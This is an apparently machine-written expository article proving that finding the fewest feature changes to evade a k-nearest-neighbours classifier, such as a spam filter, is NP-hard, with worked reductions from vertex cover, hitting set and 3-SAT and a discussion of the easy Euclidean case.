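# The computational hardness of evading a k-nearest-neighbours classifier with few feature changes

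## What is the attacker trying to compute?

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier, or k-NN, keeps a set of labelled training examples, the stored points, and gives a new input the majority label of the k stored points closest to it. Classifiers filter spam and flag fraud, so some people have a reason to fool them. A spammer, for example, wants to get a message past the filter while changing as few words as possible, because every change weakens the sales pitch. Finding the smallest set of changes that fools a k-NN is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

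Evasion means changing an input at test time so that a fixed classifier gives it a different label. It differs from poisoning, where the attacker changes the classifier itself by tampering with the training data.

### The vote and its ties

Each input is a list of n features. In a spam filter, a feature might be 1 if a certain word appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't. A natural distance between two such lists is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. For numerical features, the familiar choice is straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

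Suppose there are two labels, positive and negative, and k is odd. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes the vote using a ball that grows around the input. The input gets whichever label first has (k+1)/2 stored points inside the ball (one point for k = 1, two for k = 3). Sometimes both labels reach that number at the same radius, for example when k = 1 and the nearest positive and nearest negative points are equally far away. The paper's convention is to give the input the positive label in such cases.

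When k is odd, ties can occur only at inputs for which the set of k closest points is not unique. With an even k, every input can tie. For example, if k = 2 and the data are positive points at the odd whole numbers on a line and negative points at the even ones, every input on the line ties. The convention then makes the whole line positive, including the negative points themselves.

The attacker starts with an input x labelled positive ("spam") and wants to alter it into an input y labelled negative. A stored point is a target point, q, if its label is negative and a guard point, p, if its label is positive. For k = 1, y must be strictly closer to some target point than to every guard point, since a tie leaves the label at "spam". For larger k, the attacker needs (k+1)/2 target points that are all strictly closer to y than every guard point, except for up to (k−1)/2 guard points that the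 attacker may ignore.

### The problem, and who is solving it

The attacker here knows every stored point, the value of k and the distance measure. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, call this perfect knowledge. Few real attackers have it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks. But the assumption suits a question about computational hardness, because any difficulty that remains for an attacker with full information must come from the computation.

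Write f(y) for the label that the classifier gives to y. The attacker wants to solve

$$\text{minimise } |\{i : y_i \neq x_i\}| \quad \text{subject to } f(y) \neq f(x),$$

that is, to change the smallest number of features that flips the label.

A real attacker might well make more changes than the minimum. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore fixes a maximum distance from the original and pushes the input as deep into the legitimate class as that distance allows. The minimum is still worth knowing because no attacker can succeed with fewer changes.

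### What a change costs

One way to measure the size of an attack is to count the features it changes, which gives the L0 distance. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity distance is the largest single change. For example, if the attacker moves a point with two numerical features from x = (0, 0) to y = (3, 4), the L0 distance is 2, the L1 distance is 7, the L2 distance is 5 and the L-infinity distance is 4.

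These costs can disagree about which attack is best. Put a guard point at (0, 0), right where x is, and a target point at (6, 8), with k = 1 and Euclidean distance. The inputs equally far from both points form the line 6y₁ + 8y₂ = 50, and the attacker has to get just past it. Here are three places to cross:

| Crossing point | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6.25) | 1 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
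| (3, 4) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (3.57, 3.57) | 2 | 7.14 | 5.05 | 3.57 |

An attacker who pays by the feature, or by the total amount of change, crosses at (0, 6.25). One who pays by Euclidean length crosses at (3, 4), and one who pays for the largest single change crosses at (3.57, 3.57). (Strictly speaking there is no cheapest evasion here, because the line itself consists of ties and the attacker can stop as close behind it as they like. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, define the minimal cost as a greatest lower bound, which takes care of this. With binary features the difficulty disappears.)

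This example uses two measures that are easy to confuse. The classifier uses a distance to find neighbours, and the attacker uses a separate measure of how far an input has moved from x. In the table, the classifier's distance is Euclidean in every row, but the attacker's measure varies from column to column, and the best attack varies with it.

The defender chooses the distance, but the cost depends on the attacker's circumstances. Biggio and colleagues treat the cost as specific to the application. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Lowd and Meek give each feature its own weight in the cost, since removing the product's name from an advertisement hurts it more than removing most other words. Their uniform version, with equal weights, fits a spammer who wants to add or obscure as few words as possible. Nelson and colleagues also allow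 a weight of zero for a feature the attacker does not care about, and an infinite weight for one that must not change.

When features are binary, the Hamming distance a classifier uses is the same as the L0 distance an attacker minimises, because both count the features that differ. The L1 distance also equals this count and the L2 distance is its square root, so minimising any of the three gives the same best attack. The L-infinity distance is 1 for any change, so it can't be used to rank attacks.

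### A case small enough to finish by hand

Suppose five binary features record whether a message contains each of five words, and the spammer's message contains none of them, so x = 00000. The filter uses k = 1 and Hamming distance, and it stores three points. Two are spam, the guards p₁ = 11001 and p₂ = 00111. The third is legitimate, the target q = 11110. The attacker first tries changing each feature on its own, then starts on pairs.

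| Altered input | Distance to q | Distance to p₁ | Distance to p₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 (no change) | 4 | 3 | 3 | spam |
| 10000 | 3 | 2 | 4 | spam |
| 01000 | 3 | 2 | 4 | spam |
| 00100 | 3 | 4 | 2 | spam |
| 00010 | 3 | 4 | 2 | spam |
| 00001 | 5 | 2 | 2 | spam |
| 11000 | 2 | 1 | 5 | spam |
| 10100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | legitimate |

The seventh try succeeds, and since every single change has failed, two is the minimum.

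No single change works. Adding word 1 brings the message one step closer to the target, but p₁ also contains word 1, so that guard comes one step closer too and keeps its lead. Word 2 has the same effect, and words 3 and 4 do the same with p₂. Adding word 5 makes the attacker's position worse. The attacker succeeds by adding word 1 or 2 together with word 3 or 4, because each of the two additions removes a different guard's lead.

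The fewest changes needed are easy to find for a linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who knows the weights can change the features in order of how much each one helps and stop when the label flips. Lowd and Meek computed the true minimum in essentially this way, as a baseline for their spam experiments. In the k-NN example, no feature helps on its own, so the attacker has no useful order to follow.

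Evasion can also be impossible. With k = 3 and the same three stored points, all three vote on every message, so the classifier labels every message spam by two votes to one.

With 100 features and a budget of 10 changes, there are about 19.4 trillion sets of features to try, which takes about 225 days at a million sets per second. Doubling both the features and the budget multiplies the number of sets by about ninety trillion, and even that problem is not especially large. Barceló and colleagues show an image of a handwritten 4, made up of 784 black-or-white pixels, that a 1-NN classifier labels correctly. The closest image with the label 9 differs from it in 13 pixels, and there are about 6 × 10²⁷ ways to pick 13 pixels out of 784.

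A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself prove that a problem is hard. There are a huge number of routes between two cities too, but a route planner can find the shortest one quickly without checking most of them. Arguing that no similarly fast method exists for evasion requires complexity theory.

### From a smallest number to a yes or a no

That theory mostly deals with yes/no questions. For evasion, the yes/no question is whether the attacker can flip the label by changing at most b features, where b is a given feature budget.

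Someone who can solve the minimisation problem can tell whether b changes are enough by comparing the minimum with b. Answers to that yes-or-no question, for different values of b, can also be used to find the minimum. With 100 features, the minimum is between 1 and 100, unless evasion is impossible. The attacker can ask about b = 50, then about 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven questions are enough to find the minimum or show that evasion is impossible. Barceló and colleagues search over the budget like this in their experiments.

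That gives the size of the smallest change but not the change itself. To find the change, the attacker flips the first feature of x and asks whether one fewer change is now enough to reach an input with the wanted label. If so, the attacker keeps the flip and lowers the budget by one; otherwise, the attacker undoes the flip. The attacker then repeats this for each remaining feature. For 100 features, the whole procedure takes at most 107 yes/no questions, so a fast method for answering them would give a fast method for finding the best attack.

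### What "NP-hard" means

A method counts as "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. If the budget is fixed at 10, trying all the subsets takes on the order of n¹⁰ tries, which is polynomial but useless in practice. If the budget can grow with the number of features, brute force no longer runs in polynomial time.

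P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku illustrates the difference between solving and checking, because finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*).

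Evasion belongs to NP. An altered input proves that a flip is possible within budget b, and a computer can check this proof quickly by counting the changed features and running the classifier. With 1,000 stored points and 100 binary features, running the classifier means comparing only 100,000 pairs of values.

Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is still an open question, known as P versus NP. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ and that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

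Vertex cover is a standard example of a problem that seems to be of this harder kind. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and the problem is to find the smallest one. If the vertices are junctions and the edges are streets, this means placing as few cameras as possible at junctions so that every street has a camera at one end or both. Suppose five streets form a ring through junctions 1 to 5. Two cameras are too few, because each watches only two streets, but three are enough, for instance at junctions 1, 3 and 4. The problem is easy on a ring, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for arbitrary graphs. The yes/no version, deciding whether a graph has a cover with at most b vertices, is one of the classic hard problems.

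Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every case of A into a case of B with the same answer. A convenient problem to translate into is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, an example from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

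Vertex cover translates into this problem. A set of vertices is a cover exactly when no edge joins two of the vertices left out. In the ring, the cover 1, 3, 4 leaves out junctions 2 and 5, and no street runs between them. Suppose a second graph has the same n vertices, with an edge wherever the first graph has none. In this second graph, the vertices left out of a cover are all "friends" with one another. The first graph therefore has a cover of at most b vertices exactly when the second has a group of n − b mutual friends, so a fast way to find such groups would give a fast way to find covers.

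The translation just given shows that finding groups of friends is at least as hard as vertex cover. To show that evasion is hard, we have to translate a problem already known to be hard *into* evasion. Translating evasion into vertex cover would only show that evasion is no harder than vertex cover.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Vertex cover is NP-complete, so if it reduces to evasion, every problem in NP does too. According to Computational Complexity, tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Barceló and colleagues proved, by a reduction from vertex cover, that the yes/no question for k-NN under Hamming distance is NP-complete for every odd k, including k = 1.

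NP-hardness describes the problem across all possible sets of stored points. Many individual cases are easy, such as the five-word message, which took seven tries.

### The same problem in other literatures

Barceló and colleagues arrived at this theorem through research on explaining classifiers. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that receives another label. Someone who asks why an image was labelled a 4 and not a 9 can look at the 13 pixels that would have to change for the classifier to label it a 9. Closer counterfactuals are more informative, so the explainer looks for the closest one, which is also the input the attacker wants. Any algorithm that finds the closest counterfactual therefore finds the evasion with the fewest feature changes, and a proof that one problem is hard applies to the other.

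That is why the main published theorems on evading a k-NN come from explainability research. In these theorems, Barceló and colleagues use the same distance to find neighbours and to measure how far the counterfactual lies from x. This restriction matters more to attackers than to explainers, and the case where an attacker measures changes differently from the classifier needs a separate argument.

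The question comes from earlier work on spam filtering. Lowd and Meek defined the minimal adversarial cost of a classifier as the lowest cost of any input that it labels as legitimate, and asked whether an attacker can reach it with a polynomial number of test messages. Their paper also includes a small proof that it is hard to decide whether a feature can ever affect the label. For example, a linear spam filter over binary features might have weights 3, 5, 8 and 0.5, and label a message as spam when the total exceeds 11. The feature with weight 0.5 can affect the label only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. Deciding whether such a feature matters therefore means solving subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a given total. Lowd and Meek still found a query method for linear filters over binary features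 that never changes more than twice the minimum number of features.

Nelson and colleagues named the subject near-optimal evasion. They asked for an input whose cost is within a chosen factor of the minimum, and they extended the work from linear classifiers to all classifiers that split the input space into two regions, at least one of which is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Their attacker keeps a lower and an upper bound on the minimal cost and narrows the gap by binary search, without reconstructing the classifier's boundary. Convexity lets each step of the search tighten one of the bounds. With a k-NN, generally neither region is convex. Under Euclidean distance with k = 1, each target point has a convex patch of space around it in which it is the nearest stored point, but the region the attacker wants to reach is the union of all those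 patches, which can be scattered among the guards.

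## Why is finding the fewest changes NP-hard?

Barceló and colleagues proved the theorem in a paper posted in January 2025 and revised a year later. It applies to binary features and Hamming distance, for every odd k. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) cites the theorem in a survey of which models make the closest counterfactual hard to compute. The survey classes the problem as hard for k-NN and for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, and as easy for single decision trees and linear classifiers.

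A reduction can only transfer hardness from one problem to another, so the proof has to start from a problem already shown to be hard. *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (Johnson, 2012) credits Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin with independently arriving at the idea of NP-completeness in 1971. Cook's hard problem was satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The next year, Karp's *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* used reductions to show that 21 more problems, including vertex cover, are NP-complete. Reducing vertex cover to evasion shows that finding the fewest changes is NP-hard too.

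### The published proof

Barceló and colleagues use a puzzle about a table of 0s and 1s as an intermediate step in their proof. The player may flip up to a given number of columns, turning every 0 in them into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The player wins if every row then contains fewer 1s than the number of flipped columns.

Such a table can represent a graph, with one row for each edge and one column for each vertex. Each row has 1s in the columns of its edge's two ends, and an extra last column is all 1s. Suppose the player flips the last column and the columns of a set U of vertices. Let a be the number of an edge's ends that are in U. The number of 1s in that edge's row is then |U| + 2 − 2a. Since the player has flipped |U| + 1 columns, the row passes exactly when a is at least 1. A player who doesn't flip the last column must flip the columns of both ends of every edge to win, and would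 still win by flipping the last column in place of any one of those columns. So the player can win with b + 1 flips exactly when the graph has a cover of at most b vertices.

The puzzle then becomes an evasion problem. The padded rows are the guard points, x is 1 in every feature, and flipping a column corresponds to changing a feature. For k = 2p + 1, the paper uses p + 1 target points, and the player may fail on p rows because an attacker can ignore p guards at that k. This allowance doesn't make the problem easier, because adding p separate edges to the graph, each between two new vertices, uses it up.

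The last step of the printed proof has a small gap. A row with exactly as many 1s as there are flipped columns fails the puzzle, but the corresponding guard would not stop the attacker. Such rows never occur, which closes the gap. Each row starts with three 1s and each flip changes the count by one, so if the number of flips is even, the count is odd, and vice versa. The two are therefore never equal.

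### A shorter proof for k = 1

When k = 1, the puzzle is unnecessary, and the stored points can come directly from the graph. For any graph with n vertices and at least one edge, the construction uses n + 1 binary features, one for each vertex plus one extra.

- The original input x is 0 everywhere.
- The only target point, q, is 1 in every vertex feature and 0 in the extra feature.
- Each edge e gives one guard point, p_e, which is 0 at the two ends of e and 1 everywhere else, including the extra feature.

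The feature budget b is the number of vertices allowed in the cover. A computer can write all this down quickly. A graph with 1,000 vertices and 5,000 edges becomes 5,001 stored points with 1,001 features each, or about five million 0s and 1s.

Before any change, x differs from q in all n vertex features, so d(x, q) = n. It differs from each guard in the extra feature and in the n − 2 features for vertices that are not ends of the guard's edge, so d(x, p_e) = n − 1. Every guard is one step closer to x than the target is, and x has the guards' label.

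Suppose the attacker now flips the features of a vertex set U from 0 to 1. Since q is 1 in all of them, each flip brings the input one step closer to q, and

$$d(y,q) = n - |U|.$$

A flip also brings the input one step closer to p_e, unless the vertex is an end of e. In that case p_e has a 0 there, and the input moves one step away. Writing |U ∩ e| for the number of ends of e that are in U, this gives

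$$d(y,p_e) = n - |U| - 1 + 2|U \cap e|.$$

Subtracting one distance from the other leaves

$$d(y,p_e) - d(y,q) = 2|U \cap e| - 1.$$

If U contains neither end of e, the difference is −1 and the guard is still closer than the target. With one end in U the difference is 1, and with both it is 3, so the target is closer. The input y is therefore closer to q than to every guard exactly when U is a vertex cover, meaning that it contains at least one end of every edge.

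The attacker could also flip the extra feature. That moves the input one step away from q and one step towards every guard, so the difference drops to 2|U ∩ e| − 3, which is positive only if both ends of e are in U. An attacker who succeeds this way has flipped both ends of every edge, so U is already a cover and the attacker could have succeeded with one fewer change by leaving the extra feature alone.

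So an evasion with at most b changes exists exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of at most b vertices. A fast method for finding the smallest evasion would therefore also solve vertex cover, which is NP-hard, so finding the smallest evasion is NP-hard too. The smallest evasion and the smallest cover are the same size, which also matters for how well a fast method can approximate the optimum.

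The difference between the two distances is always odd, so ties never occur and the proof doesn't depend on how they are broken. The proof also works with the labels swapped, so it is just as hard to find the fewest changes that turn a legitimate message into one the filter calls spam.

### The ring of five streets

The ring of five junctions from the camera example gives six features, one target and five guards. The table lists the distance from each stored point to x and to three altered inputs.

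| Stored point | 000000 (no change) | 100000 (flip 1) | 101000 (flip 1, 3) | 101100 (flip 1, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 111110 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Guard of street 1–2, 001111 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Guard of street 2–3, 100111 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Guard of street 3–4, 110011 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Guard of street 4–5, 111001 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Guard of street 5–1, 011101 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Label | guards' | guards' | guards' | target's |

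Flipping feature 1 makes the target closer than two of the guards, the ones for the two streets that meet at junction 1. The other three guards are still one step closer than the target. After the attacker also flips feature 3, only the guard of street 4–5 is closer, at distance 2 against the target's 3. That one guard is enough to keep the label unchanged, just as a set of cameras fails if it leaves one street unwatched. Flipping feature 4 as well leaves the target at distance 2 and the nearest guards at distance 3.

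Two changes are too few, as two cameras were, because they always leave at least one guard ahead. The smallest successful evasion uses three changes.

Flipping the extra feature as well as these three would undo the evasion, because the input 101101 is at distance 3 from the target but only 2 from the guard of street 1–2.

### Larger odd k

For k = 3 or more, the attacker has to win a vote among several neighbours. The proof still works if all but one of the votes always cancel out. For numerical features and L1 distance, Barceló and colleagues arrange this by placing k − 1 filler points near the original input, half with each label. They also add a feature and give the remaining stored points a very large value in it, which keeps them far away. For binary features, which can't hold a large value, a long block of features has the same effect.

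The construction starts with the points from the shorter proof and appends a block of 2n + k features. The original input is 0 throughout the block, while q and all the guards are 1. The construction then adds k − 1 fillers. Each filler is 0 everywhere except for a single 1 in the block, in a different position for each filler so that no two are identical. Half the fillers have the target's label and half have the guards'.

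The budget never needs to exceed n, because flipping all n vertex features always works. After at most n changes, the input is at most n + 1 steps from every filler and at least n + k steps from q and every guard. Since k is at least 3, the fillers are always the k − 1 nearest points. Their votes cancel, so the next nearest point, which is either q or a guard, decides the class.

That last vote is decided the same way as for k = 1. Flipping a feature of the input in the block doesn't help the attacker, because it changes the input's distance to q and to every guard by the same amount. The attacker must still flip the features for the vertices of a cover, so the smallest evasion is the same size as for k = 1.

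For the ring and k = 3, the block has 13 features and there are two fillers, one with each label. After the attacker flips features 1, 3 and 4, the fillers are at distance 4, the target is at 15 and the nearest guards are at 16. The target and one filler outvote the other filler, so the attack succeeds. If the attacker flips only 1 and 3, the guard of street 4–5 is at distance 15 and the target is at 16, so the guard is the third-nearest point and the attack fails.

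### Checking an answer

An NP-complete problem must also be in NP. The yes/no question about evasion is in NP because a "yes" answer can be checked quickly using the altered input. Barceló and colleagues call this half of the theorem straightforward. Together with the reduction, it makes the question NP-complete for every odd k.

Nobody knows how to produce a short proof of a "no" answer for every data set, although counting streets proves that two changes are too few on the ring. An attacker who has found a ten-word evasion can show the message as proof, but a defender may have no comparable proof that no such evasion exists.

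The theorem rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and NP differ, and experts disagree about when anyone will settle that question. Basu and Sabin quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who now feels that a proof that P and NP differ "is not far". On the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Even a proof that P equals NP might not help an attacker much, because the resulting method could be too slow to use, as Basu and Sabin point out.

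NP-hardness also doesn't imply that the attacker needs exponential time, meaning time that multiplies by some fixed factor with each added feature. The exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, is that satisfiability needs exponential time. But Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) refers to an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis. Fortnow expects that the algorithm will never beat existing satisfiability solvers in practice. NP-hardness doesn't rule out methods of attack that are much faster than trying every subset but still slower than polynomial time.

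### From formulas to stored points

The usual proof that vertex cover is NP-hard starts from 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "A is false, or B is true, or C is false". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

The formula becomes a graph with two vertices for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", joined by an edge. Each clause becomes a triangle with one corner for each alternative, and an edge joins each corner to the matching variable vertex. Every cover needs at least one vertex from each variable's pair and at least two from each triangle, so with v variables and c clauses it has at least v + 2c vertices.

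A cover of exactly this size leaves out one corner of each triangle. It must then contain the variable vertex joined to that corner, so the variable has the value that the corner stands for. These values satisfy every clause. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a cover of this size, since each triangle can leave out a corner whose alternative is true.

Together, the two translations turn a logic problem into the problem of evading a spam filter. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a graph with 1,400 vertices and 2,500 edges, which then becomes a 1-NN classifier with 1,401 features and 2,501 stored points. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when an attacker can fool this classifier with 900 changes.

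Artelt and colleagues translate 3-SAT directly, without a graph, into a k-NN regressor, which predicts a number by averaging the values of the k nearest stored points. The regressor uses Euclidean distance. Each clause contributes eight stored points, one for each way to set its three variables, and all their remaining features are ½. The point whose setting violates the clause has a huge value, and the other seven have the value 0.

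Because of the ½s, an input's distance to a clause's eight points depends only on that clause's three variables. The nearest of the eight matches the input's values for those variables. When k equals the number of clauses, the regressor averages exactly one point per clause, and it predicts 0 only if the input satisfies the whole formula.

In this construction, reaching the wanted output is hard even if the attacker can change any number of features. When the stored points are built from a graph, the attacker can always succeed by turning x into a copy of q, and the only difficulty is succeeding with few changes. The regressor's k also grows with the formula, so this proof, unlike the vertex-cover proofs, doesn't show whether the problem is hard when k is fixed at 1 or 3.

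### Many guards, few changes

The connection with covering also holds for data sets that aren't built from graphs. For any binary data with k = 1, an attacker aiming for one target point q should change only features in which x and q differ. Changing a feature in which they already agree moves the input away from q by at least as much as from any guard, so it never helps the attacker.

Each such change brings the input one step closer to q. A guard that agrees with q on that feature also gets one step closer, so its lead stays the same. A guard that agrees with x gets one step further away, and its lead shrinks by two. If a guard p starts with a lead of g = d(x, q) − d(x, p) steps, where g is zero or more, the attacker needs at least

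$$\lfloor g/2 \rfloor + 1$$

changes from the features in which p agrees with x and q doesn't. (The brackets mean rounding down.) A guard that starts out further away than q needs no changes at all.

Each guard thus has a list of useful features and a minimum number to pick from it. The attacker wants the smallest set of features that meets every guard's minimum. If there are several target points, the attacker solves this problem for each one and keeps the smallest set found.

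In the earlier spam example, the two guards' lists have no word in common, so the attacker only needs to pick one word from each. The problem is also easy with a single guard, because any large enough selection of words from its list works. This is why the hardness proof for binary features needs an unlimited number of guards. Barceló and colleagues note that with binary features the problem is not hard when each label has only (k+1)/2 stored points, although that many are enough to make it hard with numerical features and L1 distance.

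The difficulty comes from overlaps between the lists. On the ring, the five guards require a change from {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 1} respectively. One change can satisfy two guards, so three changes are enough for all five. To find the fewest changes, the attacker has to work out which overlaps to use, which is a covering problem. When every list has two features and at least one of them must change, the problem is vertex cover. Longer lists give a more general problem called hitting set.

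The problem remains hard even when the overlaps are small. Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer proved that vertex cover, which they call node cover, is NP-complete even when no vertex has more than three edges. In the classifier built from such a graph, each guard requires at least one of two changes, and no change satisfies more than three guards. If no vertex has more than two edges, the graph consists of separate paths and rings, and a smallest cover is easy to find.

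## Which distances, costs and values of k make the problem hard?

Finding the fewest changes is NP-hard under Hamming distance, but a closely related problem is easy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) considered a 1-NN with numerical features, using Euclidean distance both to classify inputs and to measure the attacker's change. To their surprise, they found a polynomial-time method for computing the shortest change, although the corresponding problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and for ensembles of decision trees.

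### Why Euclidean distance helps

Write ‖v‖ for the Euclidean length of v. An altered input y is at least as close to the target q as to the guard p when ‖y − q‖² ≤ ‖y − p‖². Multiplying out both sides produces the term ‖y‖² on each, and the two cancel. What remains is

$$2(q-p)\cdot y \;\geq\; \|q\|^2-\|p\|^2.$$

The stored points are fixed, so y is the only variable in the condition. The condition is a linear inequality, meaning that a weighted sum of y's features must reach a threshold. Each guard gives one such inequality, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a polyhedron, a convex region with flat sides.

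Finding the point of a polyhedron closest to x is a convex quadratic program, and Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1980 that such programs can be solved in polynomial time. The attacker solves one program for each target point and keeps the smallest change. If the change is measured by the L1 or L-infinity norm instead, the inequalities stay the same and the programs become linear, which is no harder. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* that features with a limited range, such as pixels that must stay between 0 and 1, only add more linear inequalities.

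The best attack doesn't always lie on the straight line from x to a target point, although an earlier paper mentioned by Wang and colleagues assumed that it does. For example, if x is at (0, 0), a guard at (0, 10) and a target at (2, 10), the boundary between the two stored points is the vertical line y₁ = 1. An attacker moving straight towards the target crosses it at (1, 5), after about 5.1 units, while one moving sideways crosses it at (1, 0), after one unit. Moving both stored points further up lengthens the straight-line attack without limit, but the sideways distance stays the same.

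With several guards, the closest point may lie at a corner where boundaries meet, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features. Computing the full Voronoi diagram, which divides the space into regions by nearest stored point, is therefore practical only for a few features. The quadratic program finds the closest point without listing the corners.

If a guard is at the same point as the target, every input is equally far from both, so the inequality always holds even though the target is never strictly closer. Barceló and colleagues therefore first check that some input satisfies all the inequalities strictly.

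### The price of a larger k

For larger k, the attacker must also choose which (k+1)/2 target points to approach and which (k−1)/2 guards to ignore. Each choice again gives a set of linear inequalities, and therefore one quadratic program to solve.

The number of choices grows quickly with k. With 500 target points and 500 guards, k = 1 requires 500 programs, k = 3 about 62 million, and k = 5 about 2.6 trillion. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) instead counts one polyhedron for each set of k stored points that could be the nearest, and this number grows in a similar way. For N stored points, the running time is N raised to a power that grows in proportion to k. This is polynomial for each fixed k, but already impractical at k = 5.

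Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is W[1]-hard in k. W[1] is the counterpart of NP for questions about how running time depends on a parameter such as k. Few experts expect a W[1]-hard problem to have an algorithm in which a larger k multiplies the running time but leaves the power of N unchanged. If k can grow with the data, the problem is NP-complete.

Their proof starts from the problem of finding s mutual friends in a network where everyone has the same number of friends. Each person becomes a target point. The original input and s guards are at the origin (in the paper, the guards are very slightly apart), and k is 2s − 1. The attacker therefore needs s target points that are at least as close to the changed input as the origin is, since ties go to the attacker.

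The construction places every target at the same distance α from the origin. Two friends are also α apart, but two strangers are further apart than that. If s targets are all friends, they and the origin form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Its centre is equally far from all the corners, and the attacker gets there with a change of length

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{s}{2(s+1)}}.$$

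If any two of the s targets are strangers, the attacker has to go further, so the length of the shortest evasion can be used to determine whether the network contains s mutual friends.

In a ring of five people, each person is friends with only the two next to them. The construction uses 27 features and places friends at distance α ≈ 2.83 and strangers at about 3.46. At k = 5, three mutual friends would allow an evasion of length 1.73, but the ring has no such group, and its shortest evasion has length 1.83.

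These results assume two labels. For k = 1, extra labels make no difference, because the attacker can treat all the other labels as one. For k = 3 and above, the method of Barceló and colleagues extends to more labels, but its running time is exponential in the number of labels. They leave open whether a polynomial-time method exists when that number is unlimited.

### Paying by the feature

The next case keeps the Euclidean 1-NN and the numerical features, but the cost is again the number of features changed. A fraudster who can falsify only a few fields of a loan application, but can write anything in them, faces roughly this cost. The polyhedra are the same as before, but the cost is no longer convex. Under a convex cost, the midpoint between two inputs never costs more than the average of their costs. Here, changing only feature 1 costs 1, and so does changing only feature 2, but the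 input halfway between those two has both features changed and costs 2.

Finding the fewest changes is NP-hard here too, by a short reduction from hitting set. In that problem, which generalises vertex cover, the goal is to pick as few elements as possible so that every given set contains at least one of them. The reduction has one feature for each of the n elements. Let x be 0 on every feature and q be 1 on every feature. For each set A, the reduction also stores a guard p_A that is 0 on the elements of A and 1 everywhere else.

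The target and this guard differ only on A, so

$$\|y-p_A\|^2-\|y-q\|^2=\sum_{i\in A}\left(y_i^2-(y_i-1)^2\right)=2\sum_{i\in A}y_i-|A|.$$

The input is therefore at least as close to q as to p_A exactly when its values on A add up to |A|/2 or more. If the attacker changes no feature in A, the sum is 0 and p_A stays closer. If the attacker raises one of them to n, the sum is large enough whatever the size of A, provided that no other feature has become negative. Only the number of changed features counts, not the size of each change, so the attacker can use n every time. The changed features must include at least one from every set, and any choice that does so succeeds. The minimum number of changes is therefore the size of the smallest hitting set.

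The two costs lead to different changes even with a single guard. If A has six elements, the values on A must add up to at least 3. An attacker minimizing Euclidean length raises all six features to 0.5, a change of length 1.22. An attacker minimizing the number of changed features raises one of them to 3 or more.

Most real features can't take arbitrary values. If features must stay between 0 and 1, the six-feature ring and the other graph constructions from the Hamming proof also work under Euclidean distance. Without that limit, the constructions fail because the attacker can set the extra feature to −1 and beat every guard with one change.

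The hitting-set argument also covers many other distances. The L_p distance (p here is an exponent, not a guard) adds the p-th powers of the differences and takes the p-th root. It is the L1 distance when p = 1 and the Euclidean distance when p = 2. For any finite p above 1, one large enough change can outweigh any number of small differences, so the same reduction works. At p = 1, no single feature can contribute more than the gap between the two stored values, but in that case the graph construction also works for unlimited features.

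Any hardness proof for k = 1 also applies to larger odd k if the training data may contain repeated examples. Storing each point (k+1)/2 times gives the copies of the nearest point a majority of the k votes, so the k-NN classifier assigns the same labels as the 1-NN classifier did on the original data.

### No half words

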